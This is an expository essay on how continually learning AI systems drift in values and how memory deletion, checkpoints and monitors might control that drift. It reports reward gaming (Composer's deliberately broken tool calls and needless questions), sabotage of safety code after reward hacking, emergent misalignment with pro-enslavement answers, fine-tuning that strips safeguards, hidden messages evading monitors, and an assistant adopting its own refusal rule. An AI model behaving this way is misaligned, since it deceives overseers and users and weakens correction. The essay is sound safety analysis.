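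The clearest exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Cursor's Tab model, which suggests the next piece of code, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. Engineers turn users' reactions into rewards, retrain the model and release a new version as often as every five hours.

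Cursor measured only small gains. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Composer also learned to make broken tool calls, which avoided negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

These are working habits and can hardly be called values, but they show that learning from users can push a deployed model in a direction its developer didn't intend. Cursor had a chart of how often Composer made edits, but if a model slowly became less frank with its users, the change might not show up on any chart.

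Other companies sell the same idea to businesses. The start-up Trajectory lets clients retrain open models on feedback from their own staff, and UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* lists the legal AI company Harvey as one of Trajectory's users. Noeri has announced a system that would improve a client's instructions, tools and sometimes weights, but its results are not yet public. Oak Lab, co-founded by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton, has so far stated only its aim of building agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

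### Models that write their own training data

In the systems above, people decide what counts as a good example. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, SEAL, that lets the model make part of that decision. The model is given a passage and writes out its implications in a text called a self-edit. The software fine-tunes the model on this text, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing the passage again. If a self-edit leads to better answers, further training makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits.

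A 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7 per cent of these questions correctly before any update and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Training on the passage and SEAL's self-edits raised this to 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent achieved with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages at once, it reached 43.8 per cent.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model or the software around it. Both studies, however, restricted self-edits to training data and settings such as the learning rate.

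*Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, treats a model as a set of learning processes nested inside one another, each with its own stream of information. In their prototype, HOPE, some parts change quickly with the immediate context and others change slowly. HOPE did well on tests of language and long contexts, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM, quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said the results do not solve the problem of forgetting. A model of this kind might keep its values in the slow parts, where one conversation would hardly change them, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

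One successor, *VisionHOPE* (2026), applies the idea to images. It limits the size of each update and proves that this makes its memory updates non-expansive, meaning they do not enlarge differences between two states. This corresponds roughly to a carry-over of at most 1 in the earlier arithmetic.

By November 2026, researchers were also letting models edit weights directly. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by changing about 0.016 per cent of its weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit was equivalent to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Astra had also been told in its prompt that the small model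 might be getting stuck in loops.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, asked whether a model could do this to itself. They gave Qwen models of four sizes access to their own weights, their graded answers to practice problems and a limited number of test runs. One tool replaced a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W,$$

which weakens, by the fraction $\alpha$, whatever $W$ contributes along a direction $u$. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. Its best edit reduced such failures and raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

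Fan and colleagues say that the largest model's accuracy rose and never fell across eight sessions in which the software checked each edit before the model submitted it. But the model withdrew in five of those sessions. The change was also not cumulative, because every session started from the original weights, and fixing repetition in mathematics is very different from changing values.

### Catastrophic forgetting

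A network trained on new material tends to lose earlier abilities or dispositions, often abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network's abilities depend on shared weights, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on new examples, whether or not this raises the loss on old ones. Transformer contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly.

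Forgetting can stop a new value from lasting. A model that learns in June to give pigs more space may lose the habit in September, after a round of training on tax law. Forgetting can also erase what the developer wanted to keep. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that no barrier separates the weights behind a model's refusals from the weights behind its abilities. It imagines a coding assistant whose users occasionally object to refusals, usually for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even though nobody has attacked it.

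That scenario is a theoretical argument without experimental evidence, but researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for under 20 cents. Ordinary instruction data, with no harmful intent, also weakened the safeguards, though less. The models tested are now old, and the result is best read as the origin of the concern.

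Zweiger and colleagues also found forgetting with SEAL. As they updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" on *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports more mixed results. Methods that train a model to imitate a better-informed teacher accumulated knowledge stably but struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at replacing facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A method that preserves old facts well might also preserve a bad value the model already has.

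### Elastic weight consolidation

IBM sorts the remedies into three groups. Replay mixes old examples in with the new, other methods add capacity to the network, and regularisation limits how far important weights can move. The best-known regularisation method is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

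$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value after the earlier training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's outputs on the old task are to that weight. The penalty for changing a weight increases with $F_i$ and almost disappears when $F_i$ is near zero.

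Take a single weight whose old value is 0, and suppose that the new task alone would move it to 1, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

$$(\theta - 1) + \lambda F\theta = 0, \qquad \theta = \frac{1}{1+\lambda F}.$$

With no penalty, the weight moves to 1. It stops at 0.5 if $\lambda F$ is 1, and at 0.1 if $\lambda F$ is 9.

Over many updates, drift depends on which old value the penalty refers to. Suppose $\lambda F$ stays at 9 and each new batch of data would, without the penalty, move the weight one unit beyond its present position. If the penalty always refers to the original value of 0, the weight after each update is $(\theta_k + 1)/10$, which never exceeds 0.12. If the developer resets the reference point to the current value after every update, the penalty slows drift but doesn't limit it, and the weight moves by 0.1 each time,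 reaching 5 after fifty updates.

The penalty depends only on how much the old behaviour relied on a weight, so it protects flattery as strongly as honesty if the earlier training instilled both. If the developer estimates $F_i$ from programming tasks alone, the penalty may also fail to protect weights that matter mainly for refusing dangerous requests. Staying close to the old weights doesn't guarantee the old behaviour either. In the experiments on preferences hidden in lists of numbers, such a penalty made the transfer stronger.

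### When narrow training changes broad conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Loss of safety training would explain a model that obeys harmful requests more readily, but these questions were not harmful requests.

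The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive a user.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues later reproduced the effect with other data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. They obtained misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, even though some of the models were very small. The version of Betley and colleagues' work that *Nature* published in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 per cent. The broad change is not always malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a model trained to give outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if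 it were the nineteenth century.

Researchers at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. The pattern grew stronger after the bad training, and the researchers could use it to increase or reduce the misalignment. Turner and colleagues also argued that a generally bad persona fits the examples more efficiently than a rule confined to one subject, such as medicine. On this view, the training selects a character the model could already play, which may be why a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour in the OpenAI study.

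All these studies trained models on deliberately bad or odd data. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, is closer to ordinary development. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks also tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other bad behaviour, though it still cheated. The researchers had first taught it about the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen unprompted. The result is still a reason to take Composer's broken tool calls seriously, even though Cursor reported nothing worse than bad working habits.

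### Do models return to what pretraining taught them?

Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that a model changed by later training tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because pretraining uses far more data. In their experiments, moving a model back towards an earlier stage of training was easier than moving it forward. Models with more training towards good behaviour also lost it faster at first when trained on bad examples.

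This would be a brake on drift, but it would pull models towards a state most developers would not want to release. The evidence is limited. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained them on data that pointed away from the later behaviour, so the experiments show that models are easy to push back but only weakly suggest that they return by themselves. Pretraining also does not always favour bad conduct. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, the good effects lasted through later training.

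### One user's weights or everyone's

A company could keep a separate set of learned weights for each user. Low-rank adaptation leaves the original matrices unchanged, so the company would need to store only a small file per person, which it could delete if something went wrong. The pig farmer would then influence only his own account's model. But if he rewarded agreement every day, nobody else's feedback would offset his. The developer would also have millions of slightly different models to test. Goodhart warns of security and consistency problems if a model behaves differently for different users. Another problem is that one person gives the model little to learn from. The undated essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that attempts to update weights during use generally end in forgetting or in very small changes.

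Shared updates, such as Cursor's, combine feedback from all users. Suppose each of $N$ users pushes a value in a random direction by a typical amount $s$, and all of them also push it in the same direction by a small amount $m$. Averaging shrinks the random part to $s/\sqrt{N}$ and leaves $m$ unchanged. With $s = 1$, $m = 0.05$ and 10,000 users, the random part falls to 0.01, so the common push is five times as large. Opposing political views might mostly cancel out, but a general liking for flattery would not, and the update would make the model more flattering for every user at once. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would fall between training on one user's feedback and training on everyone's.

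The choice of training data matters as much as who shares the result. A model that selects its own examples may favour those that fit its current dispositions, and two small models in the study by Shao and colleagues became less safe as they trained on tasks they had set themselves. SEAL and the self-editing Qwen models had an outside check because the researchers held the correct answers, but such answers are rarely available for moral questions.

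Human approval is a limited safeguard. One of Trajectory's founders argues that keeping people involved is safer than letting models improve themselves, and Noeri says it will send every change to a person with an explanation. But a reviewer who approved 6,000 samples of flawed code might expect the updated model to produce nothing worse than flawed code, and no reviewer could see a preference for owls in lists of numbers. Testing the updated model on unrelated questions before release would catch more than reading its training data.

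### Restoring a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Loading an old one restores exactly the dispositions the model had at that point, which no treatment can do for a person. Loading a checkpoint is also more reliable than repairing a damaged model. Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with noise, and the undamaged model repaired the copy without access to the original weights. The repaired copy regained 83 per cent of the original's accuracy on image tasks, whereas loading a clean checkpoint would have restored all of it.

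Resetting a model to its released weights also makes the old test results apply again. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and sign-offs that all refer to one exact file, so the developer loses that certification when it updates the model. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. However, if the learning changes what the model does, a certificate for the unchanged file is weak evidence of how the model behaves now.

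The developer must also know how far back to go. A developer that released a version every five hours would have 144 of them after thirty days. If a bad habit persisted once it had appeared, the developer could find the first affected version in about eight tests by repeatedly halving the range. Restoring the version before it would discard everything useful the model had learned since. If users kept rewarding the same habit, the next round of training would teach it again.

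Restoring a checkpoint also changes nothing outside the weights. Suppose the farmer's assistant learned to flatter in June, and the developer restores the May version in August. The notes the assistant wrote in June are still in the farmer's account, and the May model will read them. The farmer may already have built the crowded shed it praised. If the developer trained another model on June's conversations in the meantime, that model keeps whatever it learned from them, possibly even from text that never mentioned the farm. To find these effects, the developer would need a record of which version wrote each note and which models were later trained on that version's output.

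## Deliberate forgetting as a safeguard, and its costs

Restoring a checkpoint repairs a model after it has changed. Developers can also decide in advance what a model may keep and for how long.

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks*, proposed four principles for AI agents that remember their own past actions. Users should be able to understand the memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. Detaching them would be difficult if training had spread them through the weights. The fourth principle is that the agent should not be able to change its own memories. DeChant worries that an agent rewarded for its own reports of success could get more reward by altering its record than by working better. OpenClaw agents that can rewrite their own character files violate this fourth principle.

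### Five ways to interrupt carry-over

| Design | What the system must store | Who can inspect it | What can still carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Notes with dates | User or developer, if the notes are readable | Notes that use keeps renewing, and files based on expired notes |
| Separate memories | One store per task, with rules on access | Whoever runs the task, and the developer | Shared files, and users who raise the same subject everywhere |
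| Periodic deletion | Only the starting state, plus any separate log | Developer, if there is a log | Files, backups and training data |
| Review before saving | Proposed notes and their sources | The reviewer | Mistakes the reviewer approves, and notes saved elsewhere |
| Return to an earlier state | Dated copies of memory and weights | Developer | Finished work, and changes older than the copy |

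An expiry date can be fixed, but Lam and colleagues suggest letting a note's relevance fade with the time $t$ since the software last used it:

$$w(t) = \exp\left(-(t/\eta)^{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape of the decline, and the software discards notes whose relevance falls below a threshold. If $\eta$ is 30 days, $\kappa$ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, a note expires after 25 days without use, so a note that the assistant uses every week never expires. Expiry based on disuse is a poor safeguard against value drift because it keeps the conclusions that most often affect conduct. A fixed expiry date avoids this problem, unless the assistant writes the same note again before the old one expires.

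Separate memories limit how far a note can spread. In the earlier calculation, each case of a disposition led to 2 new ones when 20 later episodes read each note. If a developer splits the shared memory into four, so that only 5 later episodes read each note, the figure falls to 0.5, which is too low for the disposition to take over. In his post for Redwood Research, Mallen proposes several independent memories as one defence against harmful values that spread through notes. Separation also prevents more ordinary mistakes, because a work assistant cannot misapply a note about a user's private habits if it never receives one. Dabas and colleagues report that neither instructions in the prompt nor relevance filters fully stopped such notes from affecting professional tasks.

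Periodic deletion limits drift. In the earlier example with a carry-over of 0.9, wiping the memory after every ten conversations would keep the displacement to 13 instead of 20. With a carry-over of 1.1, the displacement would grow without limit if the memory were never wiped, but the same wipe would keep it below 32. Adding newer notes is no substitute for deleting old ones, since *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that harmful goals in memory often stayed effective through 100 unrelated sessions.

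Review can stop a conclusion before it affects any later episode. In the version Lam and colleagues describe, software compares each proposed note with a protected set of core facts and rejects the note if it contradicts them. This would catch a note that the farm has 40 sows if the protected figure is 400. It would probably miss Herd's example of a model that comes to count some animals as people, because that conclusion doesn't contradict an instruction to avoid harming people. Lam and colleagues have not tested the design, and they warn that a strict filter could also block legitimate changes, such as a user's new address.

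A human reviewer might notice the conclusion about animals, but only if the notes are in readable text. Mallen points out that text may be less competitive than other formats and that a model might easily hide messages in it.

Restoring an earlier state works only if the saved copy covers everything that changed. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), for instance, models regained through persistent memory some of the knowledge researchers had tried to remove from their weights.

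### Why deleting a record may not delete its influence

Deleting a note often leaves its effects in place, because agents write new notes from old ones. In a test reported in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 turns of conversation. A user who deletes one message leaves behind any memories based on it. One program, mem0, even copied the text of deleted memories into its history table. (Such a copy is a privacy problem, but it cannot affect the agent's conduct unless the software supplies it to the model again.)

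Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much information survives in this way. They planted random strings such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in 50 chat histories, as if each were the user's private token. The memory system stored the user's messages, the key facts from them or a one-sentence summary of each session. The researchers then applied different kinds of deletion and tried to recover the strings. They asked for each string directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as developers who needed a dump of its memory. For each tier $t$ of memory, original records or summaries, their Forgetting Residue Score is

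$$\text{FRS}_t = \frac{\text{strings recovered from tier } t \text{ after deletion}}{\text{strings planted}}.$$

The researchers report the score for the worse tier. When the system stored key facts, Google's Gemma 3 12B revealed 21 per cent of the strings both without any deletion and after the researchers deleted only the original messages. GPT-4o mini revealed 22 per cent after the same deletion. Deleting the originals therefore had no measurable effect, and most strings were missing only because the list of key facts had left them out. The score fell to zero whenever the researchers also dealt with the summaries, by rewriting them from cleaned text, removing the string from every tier or replacing it with a redaction mark.

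Chen and colleagues say that information could also survive in embeddings and caches (temporary stores of earlier computation), but they measured only the original records and the summaries. The score also measures information leakage rather than values. An agent can repeat a token that doesn't affect its decisions, or act on a preference it never mentions.

A preference may be harder to delete than exact wording because it can survive being paraphrased. In the same study, replacing full messages with one-sentence summaries lowered Gemma's recall of facts that needed exact wording from 0.40 to 0.32, but barely changed its recall of facts it could paraphrase.

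To clean up the summaries, a system needs a record of which message each one came from. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with complete records of this kind. When the researchers deleted only the source message, the model Qwen2.5-7B revealed about two thirds of the planted secrets when asked directly, compared with none in matched runs where it had never received them. After they removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the source, it revealed none. The first result is unsurprising, because the summaries copied the messages word for word. The comparison with an agent that never received the information is more useful, because researchers could use the same method to test for changes in values.

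Deleting everything derived from a note can remove too much, because one summary may combine material from twenty conversations. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) warns against destroying shared records this way, and *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes a method for repairing the affected notes and saved skills.

A model may also reach a conclusion again after it has been deleted. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 secrets that a reader could infer from ordinary messages spread over one to three months. The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. Models that received the remaining evidence still identified 85 to 99 per cent of the secrets, and 39 to 76 per cent after a model had chosen ten more messages to delete. The researchers had made sure that the evidence was sufficient, so real conversations may reveal less. But if the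 pig farmer deletes the note "crowding harms pigs" and keeps a month of notes about injuries, his assistant may well draw the same conclusion next week, which is hard to call a failure of deletion if the conclusion is sound.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of conduct. An agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had ruled one out and then withdrawn the objection. Agents that had never received the objection avoided that provider 32 per cent of the time. When the researchers deleted only the saved memory, the agent avoided it every time, unsurprisingly, since the session still contained the objection. When they removed the original text but kept what the agent had written about it, the agent avoided the provider 80 per cent of the time. The agent never stated the objection, so a search of its replies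 would not have found it.

Yao and colleagues' remedy is to return the session to the step before the objection and replay it from there without the objection. For a session of $T$ steps with the objection at step $\tau$, this takes $T-\tau+1$ steps. An objection at step 91 of 100 would need 10 steps of replay, compared with 100 for a complete restart. After the replay, the agent avoided the provider 32 per cent of the time, the same rate as if it had never received the objection. However, the method reuses the user's later messages, which might have differed had the agent replied differently, and it cannot unsend an email that the agent has already sent.

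None of these experiments followed an agent for months to see whether a deleted influence came back. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the same gap in an earlier audit of agents' memories.

### What an agent loses when it forgets

A wipe that removes a bad conclusion also removes the skills, promises and corrections stored beside it. Suppose the farmer's assistant once ordered feed from a bankrupt supplier and saved a note to check suppliers first. After a wipe, it may make the same mistake again. If it had promised to ask before spending more than £5,000, it will forget the promise. If it keeps a rule to avoid a supplier but loses the reason, it cannot tell when the ban should end. DeChant even suggests adding records of bad actions to an agent's memory as warnings. An accurate history also helps people explain why an agent acted as it did, so deleting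 the only copy could obstruct an investigation.

Old lessons can also do harm. *GLOVE* (2026) reports that the success rate of an agent with stored experience of a simulated online shop fell from 85 per cent to zero after the researchers changed how the shop worked. Agents that rechecked their memories against the new shop recovered to about 90 per cent. This suggests rechecking a task lesson is better than trusting it for ever or deleting it on a fixed date. Rechecking works here because a purchase either succeeds or fails, but an assistant has no comparable test of whether its view of pigs is out of date.

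Developers have commercial reasons to keep memory. Mallen expects agents to work on large programs that they have built themselves over a long time, and to need context from old discussions. Customers would presumably prefer an assistant that remembers them to one that is reset every week. Companies may therefore be more willing to monitor a memory than to delete it. Mallen thinks that repeated audits, help from the model itself and a monitor without memory could remove much of the risk without reducing performance much.

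### Memory as a stabiliser

Memory can also protect values. A record of an agent's original views can show how far it has moved from them, as an accurate memory can for a person. A developer could save the agent's original commitments and its answers to a set of moral dilemmas in a file the agent cannot edit, then repeat the dilemmas every month. Comparing the new answers with the originals would reveal a gradual change even if each month's answers looked much like the last.

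Giving the agent the commitments may reduce the change itself, since *Drift No More?* found that reminders of the original goal reduced divergence. But this may not be enough, because after Tallam restored an agent's original self-description, its remaining memories still seemed to affect its answers.

The protected record can be kept separate from the memory that the agent uses. DeChant notes that it is easier to withhold an agent's own history from it than facts about the world, which it can look up online. A developer could keep a full log for investigators and give the agent only a few notes for each task. An agent that cannot recall past safety audits would also find it harder to predict the next one. But a user who deletes a conversation for privacy may object to a log that still contains it. DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users delete memories and keeping an agent's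 record intact.

Mallen's monitor would be a copy of the model that checks the agent's actions without seeing the agent's memories. A persuasive note in those memories could not directly influence the copy. But without that context, the copy could also miss a bad action, such as a payment to a supplier the farmer had banned the week before. Mallen also expects the monitor to cost more to run.

### Who decides which changes are errors?

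A full reset removes the need to judge each change, but in practice it treats every change as an error and the released model's values as correct. Selective retention can preserve moral learning, but someone has to decide which changes count as learning.

The farmer is the best judge of a note about his own preferences, but he would save money by deleting a note that crowding harms pigs. The developer can compare many accounts and test a note's effects, but may profit from an assistant that agrees with customers. The agent would judge its new conclusion by values that the conclusion may already have changed. Mallen similarly points out that a model asked to look for harmful notes may choose not to report one it endorses.

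Evidence about where a change came from would help. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a way to find the memory that diverted an agent. The software copies the agent's state just before an action, neutralises one retrieved memory in the copy, and compares what happens next in each version. This can identify which memory was responsible, but it can't establish whether that memory is right.

To test the conclusion about pigs, a developer could also give fresh copies of the model the notes on injuries without the conclusion. If most of the copies reached it independently, it probably did not depend on one persistent user, though it could still reflect a bias that all the copies share. Lam and colleagues regard telling drift from a legitimate update as an open problem even for an address, which has a correct answer.

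### One assistant under three rules

Suppose the farmer's assistant saves three notes in March. The first is a lesson from the task, that the council rejects shed plans without a drainage drawing. The second is the farmer's preference for seeing costs first. The third is a new moral conclusion, that pigs suffer when crowded and that the assistant should refuse to plan crowded sheds.

One possible rule wipes the memory every month. Another deletes a note after 25 days without use. The third keeps task lessons that pass a test and preferences that the farmer confirms, and sends moral conclusions to a reviewer at the developer.

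| Note | Monthly wipe | Expiry after 25 days without use | Sorting and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task lesson | Lost, so the council may reject another plan | Lost if the farmer submits no plans for a month | Kept, and rechecked when the council changes its form |
| Preference | Lost, so the farmer repeats it | Kept, because most replies use it | Kept until the farmer deletes it |
| Moral conclusion | Lost, unless the assistant reaches it again | Kept while sheds, transport or injuries keep coming up | No effect unless the reviewer approves it |

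The expiry rule does badly here, since it may drop the useful lesson during a quiet month and keep a moral conclusion that nobody has examined. Sorting does better, but it depends on the assistant labelling its notes correctly. The assistant might save "crowded designs cause delays" as a task lesson, and that note could steer the farmer towards roomier sheds without the reviewer seeing it. "The farmer dislikes hearing about injuries" looks like a preference, but it could lead the assistant to leave out a warning. If the assistant added its conclusion to the farm's design guidelines in March, the guidelines will still contain it after the reviewer rejects the note.

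The reviewer could also split the conclusion in two. The farm's own records can confirm or refute the claim that crowding causes injuries, so the assistant could keep that part and tell the farmer about it before he chooses a design. But the injury records cannot settle whether the assistant should refuse to plan crowded sheds.
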